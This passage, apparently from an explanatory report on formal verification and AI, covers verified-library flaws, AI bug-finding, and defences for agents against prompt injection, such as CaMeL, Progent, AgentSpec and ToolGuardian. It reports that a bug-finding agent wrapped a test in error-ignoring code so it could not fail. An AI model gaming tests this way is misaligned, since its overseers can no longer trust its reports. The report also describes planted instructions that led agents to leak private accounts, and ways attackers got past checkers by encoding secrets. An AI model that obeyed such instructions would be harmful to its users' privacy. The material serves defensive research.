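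Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found were in the unverified C, which is little more than 1% of the total, and users often found them by running the library on platforms that the developers hadn't tested. The developers also twice found mistakes in the specifications.

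Symbolic Software responded by reporting three errors in the parts of libcrux that Cryspen had described as verified. The first is in the specification of decompression, a step in which ML-KEM multiplies a small number x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding this way requires adding half the divisor, here 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is right for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0. The second is a missing conversion in the specification of encryption, which therefore added numbers in two incompatible representations. The third is a lemma, a small theorem used in a larger proof, which incorrectly stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

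In the first two cases Cryspen's Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build accepted the relevant module without checking its proofs. The build also skipped "slow" modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that ever checked them. One of these modules contained the false lemma, yet Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan, however, replied that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change.

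The June revision of *Verification Theatre*, a paper by Symbolic Software's Kobeissi (2026), raises the count of flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs to thirteen. Nine are in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four are in specifications or proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen across six projects from the company behind libcrux and criticises the tool that translates Rust for the prover. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

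Since all four errors on the verified side are in specifications or proofs, Bhargavan's sentence may still be true of the code that users run. But a user who relied on the documentation would have trusted a proof that nobody had checked, and a future change to the Rust code could have introduced a real flaw without any warning. Symbolic Software sells security reviews and benefits from finding such problems, but the library is open source, so others can check the build settings. Anyone who relies on a verified library should rebuild its proofs with no module skipped.

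### Running a model beside the real program

Running the specification and the Rust code on the same inputs would have exposed Cryspen's decompression error at once. This is called differential testing, and engineers use it every day on Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for writing access rules. An application uses Cedar to check whether a particular user may perform a particular action on, say, a file. Cedar allows the action if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

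In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain why they wrote the system twice. The specification is 1,673 lines of Lean. They proved properties of it in another 5,714 lines, for example that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. Customers use a Rust version of 15,693 lines, which includes optimisations, error messages and parsers. The team judged that the tools of the time could not verify that Rust code directly, so a fuzzer generates millions of combinations of rules, data and requests, runs both versions on each, and reports any difference in the answers.

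A difference shows that at least one version is wrong, but not which. In one case the Rust version accepted internet addresses containing octal (base-eight) numbers, which the Lean model rejected. Such disagreements are dangerous in access rules because 010 means 8 in octal. One program may read 010.0.0.1 as 8.0.0.1 while another reads it as 10.0.0.1, and a rule that blocks 10.0.0.1 may not block 8.0.0.1. In another case the error was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid address. The two versions also disagreed about the length of a string, which can mean its number of bytes or its number of characters. The team eventually dropped that function from the language because it would have confused users too.

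Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the two versions, and the other 11 came from property-based testing, in which a tool generates inputs to check a general rule, such as that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Eight of those 11 were in the parser and the formatter, which had no Lean model. Testing covered much more code than the proofs did, so the totals don't show that it is the better method. One of the four bugs found through proof work made Cedar's validator, which checks policies for type errors, run forever on certain inputs. Random tests had missed it because they would almost never generate such an input, but Lean requires a proof that functions like this one finish, and that proof failed. Testing also saved work on proofs by finding three violations of the validator's main property before the team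 had finished proving it.

Disselkoen's team also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three needed inputs too rare for the tests to generate, and three were in functions that the tests never called. The other three were in the handling of malformed text. The tests built every policy from well-formed parts, so they never produced the malformed text that an attacker would probably try first.

A fuzzer may reach every line of code with trivial inputs. In a typical run, the tests covered every line of the code under test, but 35.5% of the conditions in the generated Cedar policies were simply "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

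AI agents have also made it practical to write such models for outside reviews. The security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having agents build analysis tools and a Lean model of the Miden virtual machine before auditing it. Miden runs programs and produces proofs that it ran them correctly. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that the work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also revealed that the library accepted a value from outside without checking it, which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds.

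### Agents that propose properties

Property-based testing needs no model, but somebody still has to think of the properties. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues gave that job to an agent. It reads a function's code and documentation, proposes properties that the function should have, then writes and runs tests for them. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the fault is in the function or the test.

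In NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, the agent tested a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The numbers should all be positive, but the agent found negative ones, which Maaz's team traced to a rounding problem. In another package, a function that should split a table into pieces kept returning the first piece. The agent found this by checking whether the pieces added up to the original table.

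The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports about more than 100 packages. Of 50 that the team reviewed, 56% were valid and 32% were worth reporting to the developers. Of the reports the model ranked highest, 86% were valid. In one false alarm, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar. Only the people who maintain the code can settle what a rule should be when it depends on an unstated convention like this one.

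A passing test may also be worthless. The agent once wrapped a whole test in code that ignored errors, so the test could not fail until the agent noticed and removed the wrapper. Like the weak sorting specification, the team's example sorting test checks only that the output is in order, not that it contains the same elements as the input. A property that rules out such wrong programs and holds for millions of random inputs is a good candidate for a proof. Anthropic and Theorem did something similar when they turned existing fuzz harnesses into theorems.

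### Bugs that appeared when models had something to prove

Category Labs tested whether a precise statement helps a model find bugs it misses in ordinary review. The Monad blockchain fixes the order of transactions before it executes them, so it has to check whether a sender can pay the fee using a balance that is a few blocks out of date. To make this safe, the design reserves 10 units of the currency in each account for fees. The company wanted a proof that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee. A violation could halt the whole chain.

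| Flaw | Review without a formal statement | With a specification or proof |
|---|---|---|
| The design protects only the sender's reserve, though a transaction can also empty someone else's account | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it | Engineers found it while proving the design |
| The design relies too early on a reserve that the user has just raised | Claude Opus 4.6 missed it; GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it | Opus 4.6 found it while attempting a proof |
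| The C++ code uses a provisional balance without arranging for a later check | Opus 4.8 missed it repeatedly | Opus 4.8 found it when asked for a counterexample to a formal specification |
| The C++ code reads past the end of one array into the next | Opus 4.8 missed it, despite a hint to look for this kind of error | The proof about the C++ code exposed it |

The flaw with the provisional balance appeared after the engineers had proved the design correct, because the code no longer matched the proved model. The flaw crashed one computer on a test network before the company fixed it. When the company gave Opus 4.8 the formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, the model first wrote a false one. It found the bug only when asked directly for a counterexample.

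The array flaw can produce wrong results even though the two arrays are next to each other in memory. The C++ standard doesn't allow a program to reach the second array through the first, and compilers rely on that rule. In a small example from Category Labs, the program stores 123 in the second array and then overwrites it with 0 by running off the end of the first. GCC, an ordinary compiler, treated the overwrite as impossible, so the compiled program still returned 123. Testing may not reveal such a flaw until a new version of the compiler relies on the rule in the same way.

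These were a handful of trials on one company's code, and Category Labs itself considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. In some cases, newer models found bugs in plain review that earlier models had found only while writing a proof. The advantage of formal statements for finding bugs may therefore shrink.

### Bugs that cause no crash

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison, which tested four ways of using AI to find logic bugs. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its invariants (the rules it should follow), usually without crashing. The tests used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed, most of them in SQLite (a database) and image-png (a library for reading pictures). According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 received the unfixed code and had to produce an input on which the fixed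 and unfixed versions behaved differently. It had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. In some trials, the researchers also told it the invariant.

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 suspected |

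In an informal proof, the model argues step by step, without a proof checker, that the code is correct, and looks for a bug wherever the argument fails. Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and uses a solver to find input values that make the program take each path.

Much of the difficulty, then, was in working out what the program should do. That favours defenders who have written down their invariants, because they can give the list to a reviewing model, while an outsider with only the source code has to infer them. But the advantage is shrinking. In code review without the invariants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, so they may have been in the models' training data. Fuzzing nearly failed here, but that result applies only to bugs of this kind, since Fuzzilli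 did almost as well as Big Sleep on vulnerabilities in V8.

The researchers used the same methods to look for unknown bugs and found several in software that other programs rely on for protection. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 soundness bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which is supposed to reject unsafe programs before the kernel runs them with full privilege. Claude also wrote five lines of Rust that read memory after the program had released it, with none of the language's safety checks switched off. Rust's borrow checker should reject this program, but the compiler had accepted such code since April 2019 and still did on 3 December.

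Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. An attacker who sends a hostile archive to a parser written in Rust can exploit the flaw only if the parser happens to contain code of this unusual kind. The flaw is more useful to an attacker who supplies source code, such as a plug-in for a tool server, because that attacker can write such code on purpose. A server that accepts strangers' plug-ins because they are written in safe Rust should therefore also sandbox them.

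## Limiting what an agent may do through correct software

Suppose Ana's agent sends mail through a program proven to send exactly the message a tool call specifies. Ana asks the agent to check her accounts against a web page about tax rules. An attacker has added a line to the page telling AI assistants to email the reader's accounts to an outside address for an audit. The agent does so, and the attacker receives the accounts even though the mail program is correct.

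The attacker succeeded by using Ana's authority. The mail program acts on any tool call from her agent, and the agent issued this one because of text that a stranger wrote. Security engineers call a program like the agent a confused deputy, because someone without permission gets it to use the permission it has. Language models are especially prone to this because they read instructions and data as one stream of text. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that by sending commands and form entries to the database separately. Nobody has found a reliable way to do the same inside a model.

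Some models resist most planted instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.8% of attacks succeeded against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 with no other defence. But at that rate, an attacker who sends a malicious email to a thousand agents would still take over about 68.

The remedy is to stop relying on the model's judgement, as Dehghantanha advises:

1. The user or an administrator sets rules about tool calls and about where data may go.
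2. The model proposes a tool call but has no means of running it.
3. A small program, the checker, compares the proposal with the rules. It is deterministic, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same answer, and no planted text can persuade it.
4. The checker runs the call or refuses it and tells the model why.

### One rule, from a file to an email

Ana's rule might be that data from a private file may go only to addresses she named. She asks the agent to total her accounts, convert the sum to euros and email a summary to ben@example.com. Before the model reads anything else, the checker copies the addresses in her request into a list, N, which here contains only Ben's. From then on, it labels every piece of data.

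| Step | Labels on the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the accounts | Private | Allowed |
| The agent fetches a web page with exchange rates and a planted instruction | Untrusted | Allowed |
| The model writes the summary | Private, untrusted | No tool call to check |
| The model proposes sending the summary to Ben | Private, untrusted | Allowed, because Ben's address is in N |
| The model proposes sending the summary to the attacker | Private, untrusted | Refused |

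New data gets every label of the data that went into it, so the summary has both labels. The checker then sends an email only if its contents lack the label "private" or its recipient is in N. Ordinary access rules, such as Cedar policies, usually govern who may use a file. The labels add a record of where the data came from.

The proof that the checker enforces this rule is simple. Before the first tool call, no private data has gone to an address outside N. If that is true after any number of calls, it is still true after the next one, because the checker runs only calls that meet the condition. The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every call the model proposes.

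The proof assumes that every way of sending data goes through the checker. Fetching a web address that contains Ana's total sends the total to whoever runs the site, so the rule has to cover the browser too. Labels must also stay attached to data when the agent saves it. If the agent saves the summary as notes.txt and emails that file an hour later, the file must still count as private.

Some calls leak private data without containing it. A planted instruction might tell the agent to fetch one page from the attacker's server if Ana's total is above 100,000 and a different page otherwise. The attacker learns which is true from the page the agent requests. To prevent this, the checker has to label the agent's decisions as well as its data.

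The rule also blocks some harmless actions. Once a model has read the accounts, nobody can tell which of its later words depend on them, so the checker must treat everything it writes afterwards as private. If Ana later asks the same agent to book a table at a restaurant, it can't email the restaurant unless she gives it the address.

### CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces this problem by using two models. One receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the rules before each call.

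For Ana's request, the program would read the accounts, fetch the web page, get the exchange rate from the second model, calculate the sum and email it to Ben. The planted instruction reaches only the second model, whose output the program uses as an exchange rate. The attacker can therefore cause Ben to receive a wrong figure but can't add a tool call.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter keeping the labels. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of its attacks got past CaMeL's normal mode because the implementation dropped labels when the second model extracted values. It reports that none got past a stricter mode that also tracks decisions.

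CaMeL works best when the request contains enough information to write the whole program. If Ana asks the agent to follow the instructions in her colleague's email, the first model can't write the program without those instructions.

### Rules that change during a task: Progent

Shi and colleagues designed their system, Progent, for such requests. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy must then expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post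 the summary.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and suggests changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence those suggestions, so an SMT solver compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically replaces P with P′ only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old one forbade. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account therefore needs no approval, but adding permission to send email does. The agent's permissions can never grow without approval, whatever the model outputs. In the tests, 6% of the changes needed approval.

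Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It plants instructions in the data the agent reads, then checks whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed.

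These results provide little evidence about the theorem, however. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection that the theorem describes. The 1.0% therefore mainly shows that the model wrote good rules. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

A determined attacker would also adapt to the defence. *guardscope* (2026) counts only one published test of a policy checker against adaptive attacks. The checker, Progent, withstood them, but the test used a single attack template.

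### AgentSpec's rules for risky actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, AgentSpec asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, run a different action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider is a much weaker barrier, because it relies on the model's judgement again.

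The tests used dangerous requests instead of planted text. In one test, a simulated household robot was told to pour water onto a laptop. A rule blocked this because the laptop was not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. With the rules switched on, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. For agents that run code, the rules caught more than 90% of the dangerous programs.

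Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so users would probably get worse results with unfamiliar dangers. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples caught 87.26% of the risky code but prevented only five of eight traffic violations by a simulated car.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

A checker that examines one call at a time may block the fifth step of a task after the first four have already changed something. Meijer therefore wants the model to write its whole plan as a program, which a verifier checks before any of it runs. His example rule specifies a source (the user's mail), a destination (the text of an outgoing email) and a condition (the recipient is outside the company). The verifier rejects the plan if data can flow from the source to the destination under that condition.

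This also helps against attacks hidden in a tool's description, such as an instruction to send a copy of all mail to an outside address "for compliance". The model may be fooled into adding that step, but the verifier can then find it in the plan.

A solver can do much of the checking. In the talk *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) discusses a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for a dollar. The business rules define the set of permitted deals, each with a customer, a car model and a price, and the chatbot's plan defines the set of deals it could make. The solver searches for a deal that the plan could make but the rules don't permit, and finds the one-dollar sale. If it found no such deal, the plan would be safe under those rules. Another of his talks, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), describes agents that submit a machine-checkable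 safety proof with each plan.

As with any specification, the rules can be too weak. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and a model that writes a shorter plan that deletes every text file in the folder. The plan passes if the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards. The specification must also require that all other files still exist.

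### When nobody is sure what is private

If Ana has not marked her private files, the checker has to rely on a classifier that estimates how likely a file is to contain sensitive data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such estimates without understating the risk.

In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on a.txt to remove sensitive details, joins the result to b.txt and sends the combined file to an outside company. The classifier gives a 90% chance that a.txt is sensitive and a 20% chance that b.txt is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if b.txt is, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction failed.

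If these events were independent, the second possibility would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272, or 27.2%. But the redaction tool may fail on the kind of data that a.txt contains. In the worst case, every failure happens when a.txt is sensitive, which raises the 0.09 to 0.1. If b.txt is never sensitive when this happens, the total is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%, which is the highest figure that any relationship between the three events can give. A checker with a limit of 30% would block the file if it calculated the worst case, and send it if it assumed independence.

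Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a smaller calculation instead and prove that its result is never below the exact one. The checker may therefore refuse actions that it should allow, but it never underestimates the risk if the probabilities it starts with are correct.

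The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at most 2% of its refusals were unnecessary. Each calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On one of the benchmarks, a method that assumed independence missed 4% to 17% of the actions it should have blocked, depending on the limit. But the researchers generated the probabilities for these runs at random, so the results measure the calculation's accuracy, not how many real leaks the method would stop or how many tasks it would keep agents from completing.

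The theorem also assumes that attackers can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. An attacker who writes a document to fool the classifier breaks that assumption. In long tasks that combine many files, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even if each file is probably harmless, and the checker would then refuse almost everything.

### Vetting tools from strangers

All these checks depend on tools matching their descriptions. A malicious PDF converter can convert files perfectly and also upload them to its author. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses this by examining third-party tools before an agent may use them. It reads a tool's description, records the tool's requests to the operating system, runs it with simulated external services and, if the source code is available, analyses that too. It turns the results into facts, such as "reads files"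 or "contacts the network", and applies logical rules to them.

The test set had eight legitimate tools and eight malicious ones, most of them altered versions of the legitimate ones.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Legitimate tools rejected | Legitimate tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Description, system calls and trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
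| All of these and the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

ToolGuardian never admitted a legitimate tool without restrictions. Its best result, 88% correct, came without the source code, because source analysis made some powerful but legitimate tools look dangerous. A simple risk score and a language model also reached 88% with the same evidence, so good evidence seems to matter more than the kind of rules. The test covered only sixteen tools, which is too few to conclude much more.

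ToolGuardian also checks combinations of tools during a task. A tool that reads a database and one that updates a GitHub project may each be acceptable alone, but using them in that order can put customer records on an outside service. The rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the risk-score version, it wrongly allowed four of the eight scenarios with several steps. However, the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together, and they warn that rules that always give the same answer can still be wrong.

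### Rules that hold and still fail

A proof can show that the checker always enforces its rules, but not that the rules are the right ones. Ana's rule would let the agent follow a planted instruction to send her medical records to Ben, because the records are private and she named his address. To prevent this, she would need a rule that specifies who may receive each file.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, observed a similar gap in experiments with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. The researchers planted instructions to include a secret in the report. A sandbox without network access prevented all harm in the main experiments, but it also blocked legitimate uploads, and the agent completed only 6 of 8 and 12 of 24 harmless runs. When the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved service,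 both the reports and the secrets got through, because approving a destination does not approve the data sent to it.

They next blocked any request that contained a complete line from the secret file. Some attacks got through by sending the secret value without the name in front of it, and others by encoding it. In a small follow-up, a rule that specified exactly what the report could contain stopped both kinds of attack, but it also rejected two harmless reports because their formatting differed. Converting reports to a standard format before checking them fixed this. These were small experiments with one locally run model, but they show that a good rule can take a lot of work to write.

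A proof can't establish that the labels and other facts are true. The model is a poor source for them, because planted text can influence its explanations as well as its actions. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore describes a system that compares the model's stated reasons with facts that the server holds independently. If the model says an email is going to Ben but the tool call contains another address, the server refuses the call. If facts are missing or uncertain, a person reviews the call. An explanation can never give the model extra permissions. The system let through none of 96 contradictions, although the researchers wrote the test cases themselves.

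A permitted action can do harm even when the rules are good and the labels are true. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices. Progent also doesn't restrict what the agent tells its user, who may act on a false answer. *guardscope* notes that an attacker can sometimes learn from refusals too. If the checker blocks an upload only when a file contains a card number, anyone who can see whether the upload happened can tell whether the file contains one.

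### How much useful work the rules cost

The main objection to strict rules is that they make agents less useful. People use agents because they can't foresee every step of a task, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee many of them. If the checker often blocks reasonable actions, its users may switch it off.

Measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. According to Singh and Srinivasa, an agent with CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much lower figure for CaMeL on the same benchmark.

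| Test on AgentDojo | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | None | 39.9% | 79.4% | 54.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | At least 3.2% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |

*SecureClaw* ran both rivals through adapters, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks, and its developers had an interest in the outcome. Still, CaMeL completed about half as many harmless tasks as Progent in the same test, so its stronger separation probably does reduce task completion substantially. Part of the loss in such designs may come from planning rather than from the rules. *SPA* (2026), which describes another system that plans first and labels data, reports that runs commonly end early because a rule rejects the plan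 or because the system can't match a planned step to a real tool.

The attack figures should also be read with care, because an attack can fail even without a checker. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small undefended agent resisted all 560 attacks in the office-work part of AgentDojo. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Anyone buying a checker should ask for this kind of test.

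Meijer answers the objection by arguing that refusals do little harm, because the model can write another plan in moments, whereas a leaked mailbox cannot be made private again. But retrying does not help if the rules forbid something the task needs. He also acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. *What Can Be Enforced?* reports that overall task success fell from 25.4% to 24.3% with one checker and to 18.0% with a stricter one. In five cases, an attack succeeded only with a checker switched on, because blocking one action had led the agent into a different attack.

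Rules that limit an agent's actions can help it complete its tasks during an attack. Progent's agent completed more tasks under attack than the undefended one did, presumably because planted instructions distracted it less often. An operator who expects hostile input should therefore compare task completion rates under attack as well as on harmless tasks.

Asking the user to approve exceptions recovers some of the remaining loss, but only if the requests are rare. Meijer warns that people who see a consent box at every step soon click "Allow" without reading it. Progent's 6% of policy changes may be few enough for people to read, though a tired user could still approve a wrong one.

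The choice therefore depends on the task. An agent that pays invoices from known suppliers does much the same thing every day, so its operator can write the plan and the rules in advance and lose little by separating plan from data as CaMeL does. For an assistant that has to act on whatever arrives in Ana's mailbox, rules that can be expanded with approval are more practical, and Ana should personally approve any change that lets the assistant send money or private data to others.

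## What verification costs and how to keep it current

A checker that enforces Ana's rules can be short enough for a small team to prove correct. The parsers, cryptographic libraries and kernels it depends on are much larger, and until recently almost nobody could afford to prove software of that size correct.

### The price of a proof before AI provers

The builders of seL4 spent about two person-years writing the kernel and about 20 proving it correct. Roughly 11 of the 20 went into the kernel's own proof and the rest into general tools and methods, so the team thought they could do the same job again in about eight. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from early 2026, reports that CompCert, the verified C compiler, took six person-years. A lower figure of three person-years probably describes an earlier version. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*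 (2025) notes that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

In the blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), one of seL4's developers compared the cost of seL4 with that of other software. Green Hills, which sells a competing high-assurance microkernel, had estimated about $1,000 per line of code, including design, testing and certification. seL4 cost much less, but still two to three times as much as ordinary software. The developer attributed the extra cost to the labour of writing a quarter of a million lines of proof, and thought that closing the gap would leave no excuse for not verifying software.

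### The square-law estimate

These figures are for small programs, and the cost seems to rise faster than the size. The early-2026 essay combines three observations, all from limited data:

1. Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.
2. The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification.
3. The length of the specification grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code.

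Together they imply that effort grows with the square of the length of the code. With seL4 as the reference, at 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, the formula is

effort = 20 × (lines / 10,000)² person-years

If verification effort grows with the square of code length, a program of 100,000 lines, ten times as long as seL4, would take 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, it would take 200 person-years, or 40 people working for five years. Linux has about 40 million lines and would take 320 million person-years without that speedup.

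Because effort grows with the square of a program's length, working ten times faster allows a program only √10, or about 3.2, times as long for the same number of person-years. The essay takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux, as the most effort anyone would put in. That would allow a program of about 190,000 lines without AI and about 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up, which the essay rounds down to 100,000 and 500,000.

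The formula rests on very little evidence, since a single project sets its scale and the third observation comes from components of that same project. It also leaves out the work of writing the specification and treats a program as indivisible. If a program of 100,000 lines consists of ten equal parts that a team can prove separately, the formula gives 20 person-years for each part and 200 in total, the same saving as a tenfold speed-up. In a kernel, nearly everything can affect everything else, so seL4 is probably close to the worst case. A collection of parsers should be much easier to divide.

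### How the forecast compares with the results of late 2026

The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. This forecast was a compromise between evidence from mathematics competitions and from software engineering. AI systems already solved competition problems in about a hundredth of the time allowed to people, but one study had found that AI made programmers 56% faster and another that it made them 19% slower. The essay advised funders to choose projects well below 500,000 lines.

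Five people ran the Signal proofs in four weeks, or about 0.4 person-years, not counting the work of building the system or the cost of the computing. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal proof from Rocq into Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The models did 97% of the work alone, and finished the rest after people spent about two days solving six very hard statements. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people 2.75 person-years, which implies a several-hundredfold saving in labour. Only the two days were measured, though; the 2.75 person-years is a guess by a company that sells verification, and the comparison leaves out the labour of building the tools.

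In a more modest example, engineers at Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on the proof about the Monad blockchain's fees. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, they write that they would not now be surprised if agents did more than 95% of that work. That would leave about one working day for a person, though nobody has repeated the proof to check.

The author also doubted that AI would help much with concurrent software, for which verifiers lacked even the basic methods. Within the year, researchers using AI agents had verified the xv6 teaching kernel running on several processor cores. The work took 102 days.

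The square law may not hold for proofs written by AI. If it did, the number of lines of proof per instruction would grow in proportion to the size of the program. A typical fuzz-harness program has 18,000 instructions and 33 lines of proof per instruction. The Signal program has nearly eight times as many instructions, 140,000, so the law predicts about 257 lines per instruction. It has about 46, even though the Signal theorems prove much more. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different processors and proof assistants and proved different properties. Of the three programs, xv6 has the fewest instructions but the most lines of proof per instruction. Together, these figures suggest that the kind of program matters more than its length.

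The advice about size has held up better. The October project covered many small programs and the November project covered one of moderate size. Neither covered anything close to the size of Linux or the Chrome browser, which has about 50 million lines. The essay suggested libraries and isolation software of 50,000 to 160,000 lines, such as zlib, SQLite and libcurl. These targets still look sensible, but the work should now take months rather than the decades the formula gives.

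### What a proof costs now

The cost of using AI provers is mainly the cost of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The best public measurement for a very large proof comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. They used about six billion output tokens to produce 13 million lines of Lean, or about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof. A line of Lean contains far fewer tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning and abandoned attempts.

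The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which performs about as well on most work, costs $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). At that price, the output for the Fermat proof would cost $120,000. Agents also reread stored text, at $0.20 per million tokens, so the total would double if they reread 100 tokens for each one they wrote.

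The same rate gives a rough price for the software proofs. An average fuzz-harness proof of 750,000 lines would take about 350 million output tokens, or about $7,000. All 180 million lines would cost about $1.7 million, and the Signal proofs about $60,000. These estimates are extrapolated from mathematics and could be several times too high or too low. Proofs about machine code are very repetitive, so an agent can generate many lines with a short script.

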